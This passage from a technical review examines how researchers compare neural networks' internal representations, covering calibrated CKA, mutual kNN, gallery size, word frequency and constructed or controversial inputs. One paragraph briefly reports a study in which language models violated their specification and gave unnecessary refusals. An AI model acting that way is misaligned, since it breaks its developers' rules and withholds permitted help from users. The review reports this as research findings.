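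Shuffling assumes that any input could equally well have been paired with any other. If a dataset contains ten photographs of each bird, the researcher has to shuffle in a way that respects these groups. Calibration also doesn't replace the correction by Cui and colleagues. When two networks both preserve the similarities present in a set of photographs, shuffling destroys that agreement, so calibration counts it as above chance. Gröger and colleagues got calibrated scores of zero from unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, which has little of the structure of photographs.

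### The Platonic hypothesis after calibration

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh's image-text comparison on the same 1,024 images and captions, with 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Layers had between 0.19 and 8 units per input, so chance could account for a good deal of the CKA scores. For each measure, they correlated the score with the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
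|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fewer vision models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure. The tendency of CKA and Procrustes scores to rise with capability weakened, but a correlation of 0.45 remained. This weakens the case made by Huh's team only slightly, because it relied on mutual kNN, but it matters more for later papers that took rising CKA as evidence of convergence.

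Gröger and co-authors concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on their overall arrangement, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They also argue that models don't agree on how close the neighbours are, because a version of CKA that counts only very near inputs showed almost no agreement after calibration. That test may have had little to detect, because with the setting they used, two inputs at a distance of 1 have a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰. Unless many inputs lie very close together, both models' similarity tables are close to zero everywhere off the diagonal.

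### A denser gallery

Mutual kNN can change when a researcher adds inputs close to the existing ones. Koepke and colleagues added such inputs by keeping Huh's 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and drawing the neighbours from larger and larger collections, which they call galleries. The first gallery was the 1,024 pairs, the second was a million pairs from the same Wikipedia collection, and the third was 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of web images with their captions.

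The mutual kNN score between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with the smallest gallery to 0.008 with the largest at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. The largest gallery also came from a different source, but the scores had already fallen with the million Wikipedia pairs. Chance can't explain the drop either, because subtracting the chance score changes the result by at most 0.009. Pairs of models that process the same kind of data, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image network, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger galleries.

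The neighbours in the small gallery were often not very similar to the query. For DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour was 0.80 among 1,024 images and 0.91 among a million. With few items to choose from, two models can pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Given a photograph of a car and a larger gallery, the vision model may pick another car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so the models no longer agree even though each has a closer neighbour than before.

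Agreement stayed stable when k was one hundredth of the gallery's size, or about 10 neighbours out of 1,024 and 10,000 out of a million. Among the million Wikipedia pairs, stronger language models no longer agreed more with vision models at k = 10, but they did at k = 10,000. Koepke's team saw similar drops with video and audio, in galleries of up to 100,000 items. They concluded that image and text models share a coarse division of the world into categories but arrange the details differently.

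In a simple example, items lie at random along a line from 0 to 1, and a second model moves each by about 0.01 in a random direction. With 100 items, the ten nearest neighbours of an item lie within about 0.05 of it, so the moves replace only a few of them. With 100,000 items, the ten nearest lie within 0.00005, so the same moves, 200 times that distance, replace almost all of them. The nearest 1% of items lie within about 0.005 however many items there are, so agreement on those hardly changes as items are added.

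Poor captions could produce the same result by leaving out details that a vision model uses. To test this, Koepke and co-authors had a language model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions raised image-text agreement, but it stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. It was then only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by RSA, and 83–92% when measured by CKA. CKA was higher because the image and text models shared mainly the largest principal components. Keeping only the top three components gave an RSA of 0.75, and including the rest lowered it to 0.55.

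One of their results fits less well with the view that image and text models share only coarse structure. When they calculated RSA separately within each ImageNet category, so that only fine differences counted, agreement between image and text models was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, a higher percentage than for the whole set of photographs. Image and text models may therefore share more detail within categories than the collapse of mutual kNN suggests.

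Part of a drop in mutual kNN can also occur because images and captions are not paired one to one. In another experiment, Koepke's team used up to 12 generated images per caption. The nearest neighbour of such an image is often another image of the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour has to be a caption for something else. Scores fell as the team added images, even when any image of the right caption counted as a match. Adding captions to each image had the same effect. Many pictures fit one caption in ordinary web data, so mutual kNN there partly measures how many items of each kind the gallery contains.

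### The dispute over what "local" means

Gröger's team describes agreement on an item's ten nearest neighbours, out of 1,024 items, as local. Koepke's team objects that the closest 1% of such a small collection covers whole categories. On this view, the "local" agreement that survived calibration and the "global" agreement that didn't are two measurements of the same coarse overlap.

Much of the dispute is about what "local" means. Ten neighbours are local compared with CKA, which uses every pair of inputs, but not compared with the finer distinctions either model can make. Gröger and co-authors varied k between 10 and 100 and found that the rise in agreement with capability was clearest at 10. But with 1,024 items, the closest match they could examine was the single nearest neighbour, which may itself be a poor match. Testing finer distinctions requires a larger gallery, and image-text agreement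 fell when the gallery was enlarged.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 approach the disagreement differently. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that Gröger's contrast changes two things at once. Mutual kNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two, You's team chose a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. This tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

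On the same 204 pairs of models, the tree score survived calibration and rose with capability, as mutual kNN did. You et al. take this as evidence that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, the tree score nearly duplicated mutual kNN, with a rank correlation of 0.968. This is because, as Shi et al. explain, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and on the image-text pairs they studied, such links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared. The remaining shared links, which do carry global information, were more numerous than expected by chance, but no trend with model size was established.

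The second half of You's experiment is more informative. The team gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

weight = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

Here a and b are the two lengths, after rescaling each model's distances to a common size, and τ sets how much disagreement to tolerate (it is unrelated to the calibration threshold). If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. On average, mutual kNN kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these settings, and the tree score kept similar percentages. Lowering τ necessarily lowers the scores, but it also flattened their rise with capability, at both the local and the global scale.

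These percentages are about what one would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10% or a little more, so the distances don't differ wildly between models. But there is no sign that they match more closely between more capable models.

### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues argue that the rival hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on tests of different strength. If two models have the same distances between inputs, they also have the same order of distances, and therefore the same neighbours. The reverse doesn't hold. If one model's distances are the square roots of the other's, every neighbour list is identical, but CKA can be well below 1. Two models can therefore pass Huh's test with mutual kNN and fail Gröger's with CKA. Shi's team arranges these tests in a lattice, a diagram that shows which tests imply which others. Huh's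 team claims that, in an idealised case, models converge to the same distances, which is at the top of the lattice, but its mutual kNN evidence is near the bottom.

Increasing the gallery at a fixed k also changes the test, because each item's ten nearest neighbors are then closer to it. Shi and co-authors therefore attribute the collapse that Koepke's team found at least partly to a change of scale. Koepke's team would probably accept this, because they designed the experiment to test agreement at a finer scale. Shi's team conjectures that as the gallery grows, the score at a fixed k can approach one, fall to zero or settle in between, depending on how the two models are related. The image-text pairs seem to be a case where it falls to zero.

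Their most specific objection concerns the calibration of a maximum over layers. The threshold tends to come from the layer pair with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small language model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so calibration reverses their order. Shi and co-authors report that in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend with size from upward (0.68) to downward (−0.85). When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

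This explanation may not cover all of Gröger's results. Debiased CKA has a chance score of zero for every layer pair, so by Shi's argument calibration should barely affect it. Yet in Gröger's table its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Until someone explains this drop, it is too early to attribute the lost trend to the choice of layers alone. Reporting debiased CKA at a few layers chosen beforehand would avoid the problem.

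### Common words and rare words

Inputs can differ in how familiar they are to the models, even when their source and number stay the same. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested the effect of familiarity with single English words, because there are good estimates of how often each word occurs. They sorted the words from common to rare and took groups of 500, each starting 250 words after the start of the previous one. For each group, they calculated mutual kNN with k = 10 between language models and text embedding models, which produce one list of numbers for a whole text.

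Agreement was highest for the most common words and declined steadily as words became rarer. Each group had 500 words, so in every group the chance score was 10/499, or about 0.02, and the ten neighbours were the closest 2%. Neither chance nor the coarseness of the test can therefore explain the decline. It persisted among words that are a single token in every model, and among nouns, verbs and adjectives separately.

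Bangachev and co-authors explain the result by splitting a representation into signal, bias and noise:

f(x) = A · (z(x) × m(x)) + noise

- The signal is z(x), a list of ones and zeros for the attributes that x has or lacks. A robin might have ones for "bird" and "red". This list is the same for every model.
- The bias consists of m(x), how strongly a model weights each attribute, and A, which holds the direction the model uses for each attribute. Both depend on the model's design and training.
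- The noise is the error left because the model has seen only a limited number of examples of x.

The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If models behave similarly, a word that occurs a hundredth as often should have ten times the noise. Agreement fell roughly linearly with one over the square root of frequency, which fits this prediction well.

This account also suggests why models might agree on neighbours but not on distances. If a model has little bias and noise, two things that share many attributes lie close together whatever the exact weights, but the distance between them depends on those weights. Bangachev and colleagues also found some support for the other two parts. Subtracting each model's average representation, a simple way to remove some of its bias, increased mutual kNN for every pair of models on a set of captioned photographs.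 Extracting attribute-like features from the representations also increased agreement in most cases, especially between image and text models.

The word experiment is correlational, and rare words differ from common ones in more than frequency. For example, they tend to have fewer meanings and are more often technical terms. The frequencies also describe English in general, not the models' training text. A stronger test would train two models on text with some chosen words made rarer, then check whether the models agreed less on those words. The models in the experiment had at most 4 billion parameters, so the decline may start at much rarer words in the largest current systems.

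Still, the result is a reason for caution when a comparison set is built from common examples. A company that compares two language models on everyday vocabulary may overestimate how similar they are on drug names or legal terms, even if both saw such words in training.

### Inputs as a random sample

The inputs in most comparisons are a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Neuroscientists sample people as well as inputs. If they show 92 pictures to 20 volunteers, they want a conclusion that would hold for other pictures and other people. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) developed a method for drawing such conclusions in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*.

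The method builds on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling. A researcher draws pictures from the original set at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the old one. The researcher then recalculates the score and repeats the process many times. The spread of the scores estimates how much the result depends on the choice of pictures. A two-factor bootstrap resamples pictures and volunteers together, but it exaggerates the uncertainty. Some of the variation belongs to a particular volunteer's response to a particular picture. Resampling only the pictures, or only the volunteers, counts this part once, whereas resampling both counts it three times. Schütt's team corrects for this with

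corrected variance = 2 × (V_pictures + V_volunteers) − V_both

where each V is the variance of the score under one kind of resampling.

For neural networks, training runs from different random starts could take the place of volunteers. Suppose a researcher trains ten networks of each of two designs and finds that the first design's CKA with a reference model is 0.05 higher than the second's. Resampling the photographs gives this difference a variance of 0.0005, resampling the training runs gives 0.0003, and resampling both gives 0.0010. The corrected variance is 2 × (0.0005 + 0.0003) − 0.0010 = 0.0006, so the standard error is about 0.024. The difference is about two standard errors from zero and would probably appear again with new photographs and new training runs. Ciernik's check on 500 random samples of ImageNet images was half of such an analysis, because it varied the images but not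 the models.

On average, a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original inputs, and the rest of the sample is repeats. Copies of the same input are nearest neighbours in every model, which inflates mutual kNN, and pairs of copies inflate CKA just as the diagonal does. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out such pairs or by drawing smaller samples without repeats.

Public models are also a poor substitute for random training runs, since many of them share developers, designs and data. Resampling can't show how the score would change with a denser sample, because every bootstrap sample of Huh's 1,024 pairs contains only those pairs. An error bar around the score of 0.135 would therefore not indicate the 0.008 that Koepke's team found with 15 million.

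## Inputs constructed to reveal differences between models

If two models agree on most photographs, drawing more photographs at random is a slow way to tell them apart. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this in a simulation with 20 vision models and 1,854 photographs. In each run, one model generated artificial answers to a task that people had also done, picking the odd one out of three random photographs. They then fitted all 20 models to the answers and checked whether the model that had generated the answers predicted them best. Even with millions of answers, the generating model came first less than 80% of the time. They attributed much of this to the fitting, which changed each model's representation to suit the answers, but more random photographs didn't solve the problem.

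Alternatively, a researcher can look for inputs on which the models differ, either by picking them from a large collection or by building them with gradient ascent. For an image, gradient ascent calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase some measure of disagreement between the models. It then changes all the pixels slightly to increase that disagreement, and repeats.

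### Images that two classifiers label differently

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, built images that one model confidently puts in one category and a second model in another. To find an image that model A labels as a 7 and model B as a 3, they maximised

score(x) = smallest of p_A(7 | x), 1 − p_A(3 | x), p_B(3 | x) and 1 − p_B(7 | x)

where p_A(7 | x) is the probability, according to A, that image x contains a 7. The score is high only if all four numbers are. If both models give 7 a probability of 0.95 and 3 a probability of 0.02, the score is 0.02. The terms that start with "1 −" are there because these models could detect two digits in the same image.

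The researchers started from random noise and kept images that scored at least 0.75. They did this for each pair of nine models of handwritten digits, using 90 combinations of digits per pair. Ordinary digits could not have separated the models because they caused little or no disagreement.

When both models were ordinary classifiers, the synthetic images usually looked meaningless to people, even though one model confidently detected a 7 and the other a 3. Some other models were generative, meaning that they classify an image by how probable it would be as an example of each digit. When a generative model was paired with an ordinary classifier, the image almost always looked like the digit chosen for the generative model.

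Thirty people then rated 720 of the synthetic images and 100 ordinary digits. A generative model predicted their ratings best. In a second experiment, with seven models of CIFAR-10 photographs, a hybrid of a classifier and a generative model predicted the ratings best. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

These were small networks by current standards, and the method takes much more computation with more categories. For each pair of models, ten categories give 90 ordered pairs of categories, while the 1,000 categories of ImageNet give 999,000. Golan and colleagues suggest using only a sample of them.

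### Faces that separate six networks

Models with the same outputs can still have different internal representations. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) therefore searched for sets of images for which the distances between these representations differ from model to model. They trained the same architecture, VGG-16, in six ways. For example, one network learned to classify objects, and another learned "inverse rendering", recovering the settings of a 3D face program from the picture it produced.

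Their search maximised a quantity that, in its simplest form, is

U = average over models m of f( r(m, m) − highest r(m, m′) among the other models m′ )

Here r(m, m′) is the correlation between the distances that models m and m′ give to the same pairs of faces. For r(m, m), the researchers used two copies of model m trained from different random starts. A set of faces would therefore score badly if it only distinguished copies of the same model. The method is Bayesian because the average can weight each model by how likely it is to be the best, given any data already collected.

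The function f(z) = −e^(−10z) focuses the search on the models that are hardest to identify. If a model's own copy goes from 0.1 behind the best rival to level with it, f rises by 1.72, but going from 0.1 ahead to 0.2 ahead adds only 0.23. The full version also accounts for not knowing in advance which layer to compare.

The team made one set of 144 faces at random, one with a wide range of distances between faces, and one by this search. Thirty people judged each set by arranging pairs of faces according to how different they looked. On the first two sets, no network predicted the judgements significantly better than all the others. The inverse-rendering network did on the third set, and again on a second set from a new search. However, this network had an advantage because it had learned to invert the same program that drew the test faces.

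On the set with a wide range of distances, all six networks predicted nearly as well as possible. A researcher who tested only one of them on those faces could have concluded that it was an excellent model of human perception.

### Two small changes that spread out a whole set of models

Comparing ten models two at a time takes 45 searches. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, devised a search that handles any number of models at once. It starts from a photograph and looks for two small changes to it, u and v, to which the models differ as much as possible in their relative sensitivity. A model's sensitivity to u is

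d(u) = ‖Ju‖

where J is the matrix of how much each unit's activation changes when each pixel changes slightly. The search chooses u and v to maximise

variance, over all the models, of log[ d(u) / d(v) ]

Suppose one model has a sensitivity of 4 to u and 1 to v, a second has 2 and 2, and a third has 1 and 4. Their log ratios are 1.39, 0 and −1.39, which puts them in a clear order. Multiplying all of a model's activations by ten wouldn't change its log ratio, because the factor cancels. In a test on four simple models of early vision, random image changes gave all four nearly the same ratio, while the optimised changes gave ratios that were further apart.

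Feather and colleagues then applied the method to several layers of two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast parts of a picture, and ResNet-50 to changes in smooth areas such as a plain sky. The pattern held across 100 photographs and for networks trained from new random starts. They knew of no earlier report of this difference.

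They also added networks with the same architectures but different training. Some were trained on photographs repainted with misleading textures, and the two changes still separated the models by architecture. Others underwent adversarial training, which means they were trained to answer correctly on images with small alterations calculated to cause errors. When these networks were included, the two changes separated the models by training instead.

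A standard comparison would miss such differences because two photographs in a dataset are much farther apart than a photograph and a slightly altered copy. CKA on ordinary photographs measures how a model arranges distant inputs, so it gives little information about how the model responds to small changes. The sensitivities, however, are exact only for infinitesimal changes to the chosen photograph.

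### Images that one network represents alike

A researcher can also build inputs from one network and show them to another. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, tested in this way whether two networks ignore the same changes to an image:

1. They recorded a reference network's representation of a photograph.
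2. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the reference network represented it almost exactly like the photograph.
3. They repeated this for 1,000 photographs and ran all the photographs and all the new images through a second network.
4. They calculated linear CKA between the second network's representations of the photographs and its representations of the new images.

The score is called STIR, for similarity through inverted representations. It is high if the second network also responds similarly to the two images in each pair. In the earlier linear example, CKA could be almost 1 although f keeps both coordinates and g keeps only the first. STIR exposes this difference when g is the reference, because (0, 1) can then become (0, 100) without changing g's output, while f's output changes a great deal. If f is the reference instead, the new inputs have to equal the old ones,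 so g's outputs are the same too.

Nanda's team compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts:

| First and second network | CKA on photographs | STIR, images built from the first | STIR, images built from the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and standard | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Adversarially trained, both | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Adversarially trained and standard | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

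CKA gave the two standard networks a slightly higher similarity score than the two adversarially trained ones, but STIR gave them a much lower one. The standard networks also chose the same category for only 35% or 52% of the constructed images, depending on which network the images came from, compared with about 90% for the adversarially trained pair.

*What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (2023) explains that STIR can separate two effects of fine-tuning because its score depends on which network is the reference. If the original network is the reference, a low score means that the fine-tuned network has lost some of the original's invariances. If the fine-tuned network is the reference, a low score means that it has gained new ones.

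### Inverted images and robust networks

*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar inversion to deal with features that occur together in photographs. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises cats by their eyes and another that recognises them by their ears. Nearly every cat photograph shows both, so the two networks can get a high similarity score through the mimic effect that Dujmović's team described.

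To separate such features, a researcher takes a photograph from another category, such as a truck, and adjusts it until the first network represents it as it does a particular photograph of a cat. Only features that affect this network need to change, so the picture may gain eyes but no ears, and the second network will not represent it as a cat. Similarity between architectures was significantly lower on such inverted images than on photographs. But it rose as the networks became more robust to adversarial changes, and Jones's team concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

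Earlier work supports this. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) found that inverting a robust network's representation of an image produces an image that looks like the original, even for categories absent from the training data.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested the claim that similarity between networks rises with robustness, using four similarity measures and three datasets. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on every dataset. On ordinary images, it rose consistently only for networks trained on the full ImageNet collection. Robust networks also agreed less often than standard ones on the category of an ordinary photograph.

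In this case the networks looked similar on the constructed images but different on ordinary ones. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer. When they replaced this layer in the robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained one, agreement between these networks rose above that between standard networks, although accuracy fell. Nanda's results also limit the claim of universality. Three methods of adversarial training produced networks with similar accuracy and robustness, but most pairs had STIR scores of only about 0.5.

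### Model metamers

In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made the equivalent for neural networks. They adjusted noise until a network's activations at a chosen stage matched those for a real image or sound. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of two random training examples match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the original.

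People then sorted the metamers of ten image classifiers into 16 categories. They were less accurate on metamers matched at later stages, and near chance for the last stages, though each network still classified its own metamers correctly. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech recognition networks. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still found those from late stages harder than natural images.

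Feather's team also showed each network's metamers to other networks. The metamers that people failed to recognise tended to be unrecognisable to other networks too. If all the networks ignored the same differences between inputs, they would have recognised one another's metamers whether or not people could. Many of the invariances are therefore specific to a particular network and don't come from the task. Ordinary photographs don't reveal this, because all the networks classify most of them correctly.

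### Constructed text for language models

Gradient ascent can't change words in small steps as it can pixels, so researchers who study language models usually select or write their test inputs. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* cites earlier work that built sentences whose relative probabilities differ between models.

More recently, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) studied scenarios in which models respond very differently, comparing only their outputs. It tested five OpenAI models against their specification, the company's document on how they should behave. Cases in which all five frequently violated the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios with high disagreement. Many of those scenarios put the specification's principles in conflict. Disagreement between two Claude 4 models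 also exposed many unnecessary refusals.

Wu and Khosla compared internal representations on constructed text, but they designed their sentences to share a property, not to separate models. One language model wrote the sentences and another checked them, and rejected starting sentences were rewritten for up to five rounds. They also built 750 pairs of a sentence and a paraphrase with the same truth conditions but different grammar and wording. These resemble Nanda's image pairs, except that they are matched by meaning instead of by a reference network's representations. A closer counterpart would use texts that one language model represents alike, whatever they mean.

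### Whether constructed inputs exaggerate differences

Two possible objections are that few users will ever submit an image that looks like static, and that a determined search will find disagreement between almost any two models. A test by Nanda and colleagues supports the second. They changed the search so that each new image kept the reference network's representation but moved the second network's as far away as possible. STIR fell below 0.1 for every pair in the table above, including the adversarially trained networks that had scored 0.93 and 0.94. They called this estimate very pessimistic and did not use it to compare models. Their ordinary version avoids this problem because it doesn't try to make the second network respond differently.

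Selecting inputs for disagreement also makes models seem to disagree more than they usually do. If two classifiers disagree on 20 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, they will disagree on every image in a test set made up of those 20. In their study of faces, Golan and colleagues describe controversial stimuli as a "magnifying glass" and use the results to rank models rather than give them absolute scores. The ranking may not hold for ordinary photographs. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the hybrid model that came first did worse than a VGG-16 classifier when the researchers counted only those photographs.

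In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan and colleagues reply that the search can also find ordinary images, because it is guided by the models' responses. If the models differ mainly on ordinary inputs, an appropriate search will move towards those. Their score doesn't reward images for looking unnatural, and searches that started from noise produced recognisable digits when one of the models was generative. The best digit model also still performed best when the search started from real digits.

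This reply is more convincing about the score than about the search. Gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak, which may well be another noisy image if the search starts from random noise. If two models disagree about both noise and certain real digits, the search may find only the noise. A strange result therefore doesn't show that the models agree on ordinary images.

Researchers can restrict the search to more natural inputs. In the face study, they adjusted the settings of a face program instead of pixels, so every result was a face. They also kept each setting within two standard deviations of the average. In the metamer study, Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images. This made the metamers of a standard AlexNet easier for people to recognise, but not as easy as those of an adversarially trained network, so the lack of smoothness explains only part of the mismatch.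 With any such restriction, the search can't find differences that appear only on the excluded inputs.

Unnatural inputs can also expose differences that matter once a network is in use. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, since owners tend to use phones and wildlife photographers use professional equipment. On ordinary photographs, it could be as accurate as a network that relies on the animal's appearance. The two networks would classify a phone picture of a wolf differently, and such pictures may be rare in the test set but common after deployment.

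### When the search finds nothing

A search cannot separate two models that respond identically to every input, but it can also fail when the models differ. In the digit experiments, some combinations of digits produced no image that scored 0.75, even for pairs of models that other combinations separated easily.

One reason is that gradient ascent needs a nonzero gradient. In the driving example, the headlight units may output zero on a daytime photograph and still do so after a tiny change to any pixel. The gradient through those units is then zero, so following it won't lead to adding headlights, even though they would separate the two models. Starting from many different images, including some night scenes, makes this problem less likely.

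A search may also miss differences it doesn't target. Searching for inputs that the models label differently can't find differences confined to the hidden layers. Principal distortions cover only tiny changes to the chosen photographs, and a model may respond quite differently to larger changes.

How strongly a failed search suggests that two models are the same depends on how often the search succeeds when models differ. Suppose half the pairs a researcher tests differ, and the search separates 70% of those. Out of 100 pairs, it fails for the 50 that are the same and for 15 that differ, so 15 of its 65 failures (23%) involve models that differ.

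Nanda's team found it significantly easier to build controversial images for two standard networks than for two adversarially trained ones, which agrees with their STIR scores. But adversarial training also makes a network's answers harder to change, so similarity may not explain all of the difficulty. A researcher can check this by running the same search on two adversarially trained networks with a known difference, for instance that only one relies on an added pixel.
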